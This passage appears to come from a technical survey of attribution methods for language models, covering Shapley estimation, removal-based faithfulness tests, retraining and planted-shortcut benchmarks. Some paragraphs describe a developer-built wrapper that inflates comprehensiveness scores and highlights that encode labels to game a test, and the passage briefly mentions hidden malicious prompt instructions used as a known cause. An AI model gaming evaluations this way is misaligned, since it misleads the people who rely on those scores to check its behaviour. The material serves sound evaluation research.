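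The company Guide Labs trains its own language model this way from the start. In Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company describes Steerling-8B, which learns by restoring text after anything from none to all of the tokens have become masks. A mask therefore has a learned meaning, that there is no information at this position. The same paper defines an attribution as faithful if it meets two conditions:

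- Agreement: the scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training covered the altered inputs that those interventions produce.

The definition is useful because anyone who claims faithfulness must say which interventions they mean. Steerling-8B scores a token by how much the output changes when a mask replaces it, which is leave-one-out with a placeholder the model was trained on. By definition, these scores match the effects of masking one token at a time. They can fail if the stated interventions also include masking two redundant tokens together, because each token scores zero even though masking both changes the answer. Training makes masked inputs familiar to the model but doesn't remove the redundancy.

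Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods such as SHAP fail the validity condition when they use common reference values like random tokens. Guide Labs has an interest in that conclusion, since it builds models designed to meet this condition. The conclusion is also harsher than Hase and colleagues' argument supports, because a score based on an unfamiliar input still accurately describes how the model responds to that input. Most people who have to explain an answer cannot retrain the model, but they can remove parts of the input in ways that leave natural text, then repeat the calculation with another kind of removal to check whether the ranking changes.

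### Turning the response into a number

If the model's probabilities are available, a common choice of score is the log-probability of the original answer. The analyst keeps that answer fixed and calculates its probability after each removal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average over the answer's ℓ tokens:

v(S) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, prompt containing only S)

Here yₜ is the answer's t-th token. The model does not have to write a new answer, so sampling adds no noise.

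The choice of scale affects what the scores appear to show. In the earlier loan example, the two attachments raised the probability of approval from 0.10 to 0.80, and 0.40 of that increase, or 57%, came from having them together. On the log scale, the payslip triples the probability and the letter doubles it, so independent effects would multiply it by six, but it rises eightfold. The joint effect is therefore log(8/6), or about 0.29 out of a total of 2.08, which is only 14%.

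Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), because they fit a linear formula to the results, and a linear formula can predict values outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also uses the logit when it scores individual tokens.

Keeping the response fixed can hide indirect effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If an analyst scores only the second sentence, the first stays in the model's input. The model can then derive the age from the first sentence, and the passage in the prompt that gave the birth year may receive no attribution.

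Many commercial services return only text, so the analyst has to generate a new response for each coalition and compare it with the original. The analyst can convert both responses into embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, and measure the angle between them. The analyst can also use a second model to compare them, for example by estimating whether one follows from the other.

These substitutes do not reliably reproduce the log-probability results. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared rankings of the same text on a news summarization task, the five text-based scores had rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with one another but only 0.43 to 0.58 with log-probability. On a question-answering task with a different model and attribution method, the correlations with log-probability were 0.44 to 0.47. They recommend log-probability where it is available. However, in their survey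 of 88 machine-learning practitioners, which measured plausibility rather than faithfulness, 57% thought a text-based score explained the model better, against 35% for log-probability.

General similarity is a poor choice when a specific decision matters. "The applicant should be approved" and "The applicant should not be approved" share nearly all their words. A rule that checks for approval would measure the change in decision directly. In *Causal Agent Replay*, a tool for tracing failures in agent runs, Shah (2026) also prefers rules to judge models when the results have to be trusted, because a judge adds its own noise.

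### Computing scores from sampled answers

Sampled answers also affect which of the Shapley axioms hold. Naudot and colleagues compare four ways of computing the scores:

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh answer each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

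Here, "Yes" means that Naudot and colleagues guarantee a score of zero only if the measured results never change when the player joins. A sentence that has no effect on the probabilities of different answers can still get a nonzero score, because two samples can differ by chance.

Storing the model's answer for each coalition also avoids repeated calls. With n players, a direct calculation looks up two coalitions for every player and every combination of the other players, which makes n × 2ⁿ model calls. Only 2ⁿ coalitions are distinct, so reusing answers cuts the number of calls for ten players from 10,240 to 1,024.

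The sliding window is a shortcut for longer inputs. It calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring players at a time while keeping all the others in the prompt. The window then moves along by one player, and each player's results are averaged across windows. With ten players and a window of three, this needs at most 64 distinct coalitions. However, a player's score can depend on its position.

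Naudot and colleagues prove this with four players, a, b, c and d, and a window of two. The value is 1 for {a, b} and {b, c}, 2 for all four players, and 0 for every other coalition. Players a and c are interchangeable, so they should get equal scores.

| | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Sliding window, figures in the proof | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/4 |
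| Sliding window, following the algorithm | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 13/4 |

The figures in the proof are for players outside the window being absent, but the published algorithm keeps them present. The last row gives the figures from the published algorithm. The conclusion is the same in both cases, since a and c get different scores and the total is not 2.

Naudot and colleagues also tried the methods on descriptions of patients, with each symptom as a player. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini for the most likely disease, with the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, set to 0.2, and compared the embeddings of its answers. They used Shapley values computed with fresh answers as the standard. The scores from stored answers stayed consistently close to that standard, while the leave-one-out scores fluctuated with the number of symptoms. The sliding window, with three symptoms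 at a time, fell in between. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for both Shapley methods and roughly linearly for the other two.

This is a small illustration with one model, and the timings come from two runs for each number of symptoms. The standard also contains sampling noise. Most importantly, the experiment measures agreement with the Shapley value, so leave-one-out scores lower for measuring a different quantity, even when that is the quantity a user needs.

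### The dispute over reusing answers

Storing one answer per coalition makes the scores add up, but it can also make them look more certain than they are. Suppose a prompt scores 0.90 on one draw, and the same prompt without a filler sentence scores 0.84. If the difference is pure chance, repeating the calculation with the stored answers will still give the same 0.06 every time. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that reusing answers may mislead users about how random the model is.

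Shah does not reuse coalition values for this reason. *Causal Agent Replay* estimates each value from repeated runs, re-estimates the values for each order in which the players join, and reports a confidence interval for each score. Shah argues that reuse would reduce the measured variation to zero and "report false confidence". The variation might not fall to zero, because a player's contribution could still differ between orders, but it would no longer include the sampling noise.

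An analyst can reconcile the two positions by drawing 20 answers for each coalition, storing all of them, and computing the Shapley values from the averages. Each coalition then has a single value, so the scores add up exactly. Repeating the calculation on random selections of the stored answers shows how much the scores depend on chance. The drawback is the number of calls, which reaches 20,480 for ten players. Where log-probabilities are available, the analyst doesn't need to sample new answers, so most of the random variation disappears. Small differences can remain because hosted models do not always perform their arithmetic in exactly the same order.

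### Cheaper routes

Exact Shapley values become impractical to compute well before a prompt reaches ordinary length, so most tools use estimation methods that require less computation, and these don't always estimate the Shapley value.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) removes each token on its own, then adds a random sample of other coalitions. It compares each new response with the original by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. A token's score is the average similarity over coalitions that contain it minus the average over those that don't. Because this weights every coalition equally, the score before rescaling is the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value, when all coalitions are included. When only the single-token removals are included, the ranking is the same as for leave-one-out.

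In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's own tests, random sampling clearly improved on the single-token removals only when it covered at least 40% of all coalitions. That requires about 400 model calls for ten tokens but more than 400 million for 30, so *TokenSHAP* may offer little more than leave-one-out for long prompts.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt also inserted random words into prompts and checked whether those words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 with *TokenSHAP* and 0.017 with random scores, which should have shown no gap. The test also assumes that the inserted words did not affect the response, but attribution is supposed to determine whether they did.

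The similarly named *TokenShapley*, by Xiao and colleagues, computes exact Shapley values for a surrogate rather than for the language model itself. The surrogate finds similar passages in the prompt and predicts the next token by a vote among them. The calculation is fast because the surrogate is simple, but using the scores to explain the language model requires evidence that it relies on the same text as the surrogate.

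MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, saves model calls by scoring large units first, such as sentences, and then breaking only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. At each level it can use leave-one-out or limited versions of LIME and SHAP, for which the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of units. The LIME version removes only a few units at a time and fits its formula to five or ten removals per unit, whereas standard LIME uses thousands in total.

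In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, removing the text that MExGen ranked highest changed the output more than removing the text ranked highest by PartitionSHAP, a widely used SHAP tool. Leave-one-out was within 2.5 points of MExGen's best version in all eight, on scales where the best scores ranged from about 14 to 63, so the more elaborate versions added little on this test. Working from coarse to fine can also miss repeated information. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, leave-one-out can score both at zero, and the method will then never score the smaller units within them.

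Enouen and colleagues use a similar hierarchy, from documents to sentences to words, and also speed up the model calls. Their software stores the model's earlier answers and checks in one pass whether the model would give one of them again, which is faster than generating the answer token by token. They report cutting the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes. *AttriBoT* (2024) offers several shortcuts for leave-one-out, including replacing the model with a smaller one, but smaller replacements produced less faithful scores.

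*ContextCite* needs the fewest calls for long prompts. It removes each sentence with probability 1/2, records the logit of the original statement's probability, and repeats this with new random removals. It then fits a linear surrogate using LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and uses the remaining weights as the scores. In one example, 32 rounds of removal were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences.

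This works when a statement depends on only a few sentences. The number of removals needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. The 32 calls can run in parallel, and the analyst can reuse them to score any other statement in the same response. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the prompt, the method ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time.

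Unlike leave-one-out scores, the weights reflect a sentence's effect when about half of the others are missing. A sentence that supports a statement can get a low score if the model had already learned the fact in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sentences repeat the same information, since the response then changes only when all of them are removed. They recommend setting aside a few removals and checking whether the formula predicts their results. This check is worthwhile for any surrogate, as it takes only a few more calls.

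### Scores for joint effects

None of these lists of scores shows directly which players work together. An interaction score measures that for a pair of players, i and j. For each coalition S of the other players, it calculates

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

and then averages the results. A positive score means that the pair adds more together than the two players add separately, and a negative score means that they overlap.

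The interaction differs between the two prompts that have the same Shapley values. When either sentence is enough for a correct answer, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. When the model needs both, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In the loan example, the interaction is the joint effect of the payslip and the letter, so its size also depends on the scale.

Naudot and colleagues point to MultiSHAP, which extends interaction scores beyond text by scoring pairs of an image patch and a text token. With few players, interaction scores need no extra model calls because they can be computed from the stored coalition values. Ten players form only 45 pairs, but the 98 sentences in the *ContextCite* example form 4,753, which is too many for a reader to inspect or to estimate reliably from 32 removals without strong assumptions. For longer inputs, an analyst can instead pick a few pairs of sentences that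 seem likely to repeat or complete each other and, for each pair, run the model with both sentences, with each alone, and with neither.

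## Testing an attribution by removing the inputs it ranks highest

Attribution methods often rank the parts of the same input differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A common way to choose between rankings is to remove the parts at the top of each one and measure how much the output changes.

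DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores that later work on text adopted widely. Their benchmark contains seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it reads the input x, and let r be the top-ranked part of x. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

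sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing the top-ranked part greatly lowers the model's confidence, and a low sufficiency score, because keeping only that part barely lowers it. (Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.) If the payslip ranks first in the earlier loan example, its comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and its sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. These scores mean that the payslip matters a great deal but is far from enough by itself.

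### Running the test

Someone has to decide how much text counts as top-ranked. DeYoung and colleagues first set the cut-off for each dataset at the average length of the passages that people had marked. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) objects that this is hard to do without human annotations, and that different cut-offs make scores incomparable across datasets. The alternative in *ERASER* uses several cut-offs:

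1. Rank the tokens by their attribution scores.
2. Remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of them in turn, and record the drop in probability each time.
3. Average the drops to get comprehensiveness. Keep only those same shares of the tokens, and average again to get sufficiency.
4. Repeat everything with random rankings.

The random rankings are necessary because deleting almost any text can disturb a model. For film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues obtained these results with a classifier built on BERT:

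| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both removal scores, but its agreement with the words that people had marked was barely better than chance. Attention agreed best with those words.

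Random rankings are easy to beat, so a second comparison, with leave-one-out, is more useful. Leave-one-out needs only one model call per part, and a method that uses more computation should improve on it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) reports this comparison for a RoBERTa model that classifies the sentiment of single sentences. Zhou and Shah removed words one at a time until none remained and averaged the drops. Comprehensiveness was 0.218 for random rankings, 0.509 for leave-one-out, 0.612 for SHAP and 0.682 for LIME. On sufficiency, leave-one-out scored 0.040, close to SHAP's 0.034 and LIME's 0.033. The extra computation therefore helped mainly in finding words whose joint removal causes a large drop. These figures can't be compared with those in the table because the models, texts and removal steps differ.

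### When two sentences state the same fact

A correct attribution can fail this test when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose a prompt has ten sentences. Sentences A and B state the same fact, and the other eight have no effect. The model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 with the full prompt, 0.88 if either A or B is missing, and 0.10 if both are missing. A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.40, so an attribution can correctly rank A first. But removing A leaves the probability at 0.88, so its comprehensiveness is only 0.02. Keeping A and removing B also gives 0.88, compared with 0.10 when both are missing, so A's sufficiency is 0.02, which is almost perfect because lower is better.

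*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) identifies the assumption that there is a unique set of important features whose removal lowers accuracy. That assumption fails here because A and B are interchangeable in this prompt.

Removing sentences in steps helps only if the ranking puts the two copies close together. The averages below cover every step from removing nothing to removing all ten sentences:

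| Ranking | Average drop |
|---|---|
| A first, B second | 0.66 |
| Random order (expected) | 0.27 |
| A first, B last | 0.09 |

The last ranking correctly identifies A but scores much worse than chance, because the answer stays the same until B is removed in the final step. A low comprehensiveness score with a good sufficiency score is therefore a reason to look for a second copy of the information. Another run with both copies removed shows whether the answer depended on that information.

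### Keeping the amount of text equal

Removing whole words can produce prompts unlike anything in the model's training. Zhixue Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras proposed softer versions of both tests in 2023, Soft-NC for comprehensiveness and Soft-NS for sufficiency. Zhao and Boxuan Shan adapted them in 2024 to models that generate text. The tester scales each token's score to between 0 and 1, then uses it as the probability of keeping the token in Soft-NS or removing it in Soft-NC. Removing a token means replacing its vector with zeros.

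Let D be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after this change, and let D₀ be the distance when every vector is zero. Then

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D with high-scoring tokens kept) / D₀

Soft-NC = (D with high-scoring tokens removed) / D₀

Higher values are better for both. But a method's average score now determines how much text the model receives. Scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 keep half of the tokens on average. Squaring these scores leaves their ranking unchanged but reduces the average share of tokens kept to 28%.

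*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that a comparison can be badly distorted when attribution methods keep different numbers of words. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the gradient-based methods kept about 20. Random scores came second on Soft-NS with 0.132, compared with about 0.09 for the gradient-based methods. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, came first with 0.138 and kept 62 words.

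Their remedy is to raise each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average becomes a fixed value π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and m is the number of tokens. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each, and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the new scores π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

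They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on two sentiment datasets, a set of yes/no questions about passages, and two tasks in which the model writes longer text. They also ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with these averages across the five tasks:

| Scores | π-Soft-NS | π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradients | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
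| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |

With the amount of text fixed, random scores had the lowest average π-Soft-NS on all three models, as they should. But on π-Soft-NC, random scores beat at least two real methods on every model. Even on π-Soft-NS, no method was consistently best. Huang and Chan report that the methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. They could not tell whether the models needed more than a few words of context or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order.

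Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on all three models, but this is weak evidence that it is the most faithful method. Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers it combines on these same scores, separately for each dataset and model. On one of the two smaller models, its lead also came entirely from the yes/no questions. Without them, attention averages 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55.

### Tests that favour the method they resemble

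Removal tests and many attribution methods work in the same way, so a test can reward a method simply for removing text as the test does. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that a deletion test that removes one token is just leave-one-out. They compared leave-one-out with two other methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Marg replaces a word with others that BERT considers likely and averages the results. HEDGE scores a span of words by covering the rest of the sentence with padding tokens. Ju and colleagues then varied the test to match each method, with higher scores being better:

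| Method | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words | Test pads low-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method outperformed the others on the test that resembled it. Zhou and Shah prove an extreme case of this, in which the test measures whether a method's scores rank words in the same order as the effects of deleting them one at a time. No method can beat leave-one-out on this test, because leave-one-out uses those effects as its scores.

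Ju and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should use such tests to compare methods seems too strict. A deletion test is the right way to check a claim that deleting a sentence would change the answer. But showing that one method is better in general requires a test that resembles neither of the methods being compared. For example, the replacement test is reasonably neutral between leave-one-out and HEDGE, and leave-one-out scores better on it, 0.378 to 0.324.

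The way a test scores the output can also favour a method. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write biographies from lists of short facts, then tried to identify the facts behind a given sentence. One of their baselines picks facts whose wording overlaps with the sentence, without using the model. They measured how well the sentence was preserved with only the chosen facts, minus how well it was preserved without them. The baseline scored 0.725 when they measured preservation by the sentence's log-probability, but only 0.060 when they had the model write a new biography and used another model to judge whether it still implied the sentence. Log-probability rewards verbatim overlap, which is the baseline's only criterion for choosing facts. Rezaee and colleagues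 therefore relied on the second score when they compared their method with ones that use the model's probabilities or internal states.

### Retraining the model after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in 2019 to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. The tester removes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on the altered examples, and measures how far accuracy falls. A bigger fall counts in the attribution method's favour. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) describes ROAR as needing too much computation to scale up, and retraining a large language model this way would be impractical.

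Retraining takes compute, but the more serious problem is that it produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Suppose a lender's model reads an applicant's salary only from the payslip, although the bank statement also shows it. A faithful attribution ranks the payslip first. After the payslip is removed, the retrained model learns to read the salary from the bank statement. Accuracy hardly changes, so the faithful attribution gets a poor score. That score shows that the data contain the salary twice, but it is little evidence of how the original model worked.

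Removing inputs can also add information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the feature values from the information in the mask, which is the pattern of missing inputs. If a method tends to remove the first sentence of approved applications and the last sentence of refused ones, a retrained model can tell the two groups apart by where the gap is. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a related problem with images, where subtracting a feature can leave a trace that the retrained model learns to use.

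ROAR is therefore better suited to finding which features in a dataset are needed for a task. To explain a particular model, it makes more sense to train it on incomplete inputs from the start, as Hase and colleagues did, and then test that same model.

### Optimising the score

Since comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the ranking and the model, a computer can search for the ranking that scores best. Zhou and Shah built rankings one word at a time, keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. Their rankings scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness and 0.020 on sufficiency, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME. They ask why anyone who accepts these scores as a measure of quality would use another method.

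Zhou and Shah found little sign that their optimised rankings exploited quirks of the score. The rankings also did well on average on other removal tests, and were competitive on tests where the experimenters knew which features mattered. Optimising the ranking did no obvious harm, at least for this classifier and its short sentences.

A model can be modified to score higher on this test without changing its predictions or explanations for complete inputs. Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around a film-review classifier to detect whether the input is a complete review, only the highlighted words, or a review with those words removed. The wrapper passes complete reviews to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations stay the same. It outputs full confidence in the original answer for highlighted words alone, and zero confidence for reviews without them. With attention as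 the attribution method, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. Even random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

Even when the test's model is trained on incomplete inputs, an attribution method can score well by encoding the label in its choice of words. For example, it could highlight a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. One such test, EVAL-X, uses a separate model, trained on randomly masked text, to predict the label from the highlighted words alone. Hsia and colleagues obtained optimal scores on it with highlights that simply encoded the label.

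The wrapper shows that a developer can inflate these scores, so a high score reported by a model's developer is somewhat suspect. It does not show that the scores are misleading when an independent tester uses an unmodified model. Even without cheating, comparing scores between models is risky, because the scores depend on how confident each model remains when given only fragments of the input. Comparing methods on a single model at least avoids this problem, because they are all tested on the same model behaviour.

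### Models that answer from memory

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that removal tests are unsuitable for large language models, because a model may ignore its input and answer from what it learned in training. It may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed, or answer a question when the prompt lacks the necessary information. Removal can also cause unrelated changes, such as a refusal, and even a missing comma can alter an answer. The paper is an opinion piece about explanations that models write themselves, but the objection applies equally to attribution scores. Random removals of the same size, with several runs each, can show how much of a change comes from disruption or chance, but they cannot prevent a model from answering from its training.

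Rezaee and colleagues report a result that fits the objection. They use "comprehensiveness" to mean how well the target sentence survives after the chosen facts are removed, so for them lower is better. Llama's score on the biography task stayed between 0.42 and 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, across eight ways of choosing the facts, including random choice. They write that comprehensiveness "remains bounded" because models can produce plausible text from memory.

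This explanation is reasonable, but Rezaee and colleagues did not test it separately, and the scoring may be partly responsible. The model that judged the new biographies could normally answer that a text implies a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. They dropped the "neither" option, so a biography that merely omitted the fact could still score well above zero. Their log-probability scale sets 0 at the model's score with an empty prompt, which subtracts the contribution of memory. On that scale, removing the facts that overlapped with the sentence left a score of only 0.197.

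Whether the objection holds also depends on the claim being tested. If someone says that the answer depended on a passage in the prompt, and the answer stays the same without it, the claim is wrong whatever the model used instead. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can count as evidence against the explanation. Ju and colleagues trained BERT on multiple-choice reading questions, then deleted the questions, leaving only the documents and answer options. The model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. In those cases, an attribution that gave the question a low score would look absurd to a reader but could well be correct.

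A removal test is therefore still useful for measuring dependence on the prompt, provided that it includes a run with all the relevant evidence removed. The earlier example with two equivalent sentences shows why:

| | The prompt states the fact twice | The model also remembers it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| With only one of them | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| With neither | 0.10 | 0.87 |
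| Shapley value of A | 0.40 | 0.015 |

Removing A or keeping it alone gives the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency in both columns. Only the run with neither sentence separates them.

It is harder to show that the model used the prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports that highlighted tokens can score well on faithfulness without being good indicators of whether a model used its context. Even in the right-hand column, the model may have taken the fact from A and would have used memory only if both A and B were missing. Memory then acts as a third copy of the fact, which deleting text from the prompt can't remove. Editing both sentences to state a different fact avoids this problem, because a model that relies on memory will still give the original answer.

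## Testing an attribution against known causes and direct interventions

An experimenter can build a known cause into a model and check the attribution scores against it, whereas removal tests usually start from a model whose workings nobody knows.

### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but that nobody would want the model to rely on, such as sorting newsgroup posts by words in their headers. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in text classifiers and checked whether attribution methods ranked the planted tokens first. Their procedure has six steps:

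1. Choose a kind of shortcut, such as a token whose presence decides the label.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the shortcut, set each copy's label to match it, and add the copies to the training data. Also build a test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first model is almost always right on the shortcut test set and that the second does no better than chance.
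5. Score the tokens with each attribution method.
6. Count how many of the planted tokens come top.

The fourth step establishes the planted tokens as a known cause. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on every shortcut test set, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data.

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut: a single token that gives the label, a token that counts only when a second one is also present, and a pair of tokens whose order decides the label. For BERT and single-sentence film reviews, these are the shares of planted tokens that came top:

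| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The two gradient rows differ only in how they turn each token's gradient, which is a vector, into one number, a detail that papers often leave out. Taking the vector's length worked almost perfectly, while taking the mean of its entries, which lets positive and negative entries cancel, missed more than half of the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which used the mean, found single-token shortcuts only 12–13% of the time.

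The ranking of methods also depended on the model. With an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word, the gradient's length found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. Multiplying the gradient by the input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but only 29% to 59% of them in BERT. Each result comes from one training run, and the study did not include SHAP. Passing this test therefore shows only that a method can find one kind of shortcut in one kind of model.

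### Making the model depend on it

A planted feature is a known cause only if the model uses it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) criticise an earlier benchmark that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and treated the background as the correct attribution. They found that a model trained on those pictures could classify them from either the animal or the background alone.

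To solve this, they first scramble the labels. Each training example keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. They then add a feature, such as a watermark, to every example whose new label is positive. With r = 0.5, the original image carries no information about the new label, so any model with accuracy well above 50% must be using the watermark.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image models this way on pairs of similar bird species, using watermarks, blurring and three other alterations. In the 70% of models that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen within the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods, with 69% of its attribution there. However, the region covered 40% of the image on average, so attribution spread evenly over the image would have put 40% there.

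The design can also test how a method divides credit. If r is between 0.5 and 1, the picture is somewhat informative and the watermark is still perfectly informative. Let v be the accuracy of a nearly perfect model. It is 0.5 with neither source of information, 1 with the watermark, and at most r with only the rest of the picture. The watermark's Shapley value is therefore at least

½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)]

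out of a total of 0.5, a share of at least 1.5 − r. With r = 0.8, the watermark should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's scores fell as expected when r rose for watermarks, but not for the other alterations. The comparison is loose, since this v is accuracy over a dataset, while SHAP divides up single predictions.

Attribution methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a model can use either. The same problem would arise with a loan model that refuses applications without a guarantor's letter. The missing letter is the reason for the refusal, but the application contains no text to which a method could attribute it.

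For text, Zhou and colleagues changed every article in positive beer reviews to "the" and every article in negative ones to "a". The classifier exceeded 97% accuracy, but the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. In a variant where only the articles in the first half of the review mattered, the first model they trained placed almost all its attention on those articles. After they trained ten more, the average share across all 11 models was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, so a clean heat map can be an accident of one training run.

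Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned attribution method on a model trained so that it must use a known feature, before applying the method to the real model. Someone who cannot retrain a language model can plant the cause in the prompt, for example as an instruction to refuse applications from a certain postcode. If running the model with and without the instruction confirms that the instruction decides the answer, the attribution should rank it first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test with hidden malicious instructions, and a fault planted in one step of an agent's run can serve the same purpose.

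### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Unlike experimenters who plant a shortcut, most users of an explanation don't know where to look for one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as the shortcut. They classified a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed the prediction to the class linked to that shortcut more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

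Four gradient-based methods could highlight the tag in images that contained it. For the bone-age model, the similarity between their maps and a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal models, which did not use the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background.

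Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment. For models that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names. It stayed at 3 with the feature attribution method.

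*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective* covers only images and does not test SHAP. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation at this task. However, once somebody suspects the tag, they don't need attribution, because they can test the suspicion directly by adding the tag to images and counting the changed predictions, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify their models.

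### Randomising the weights

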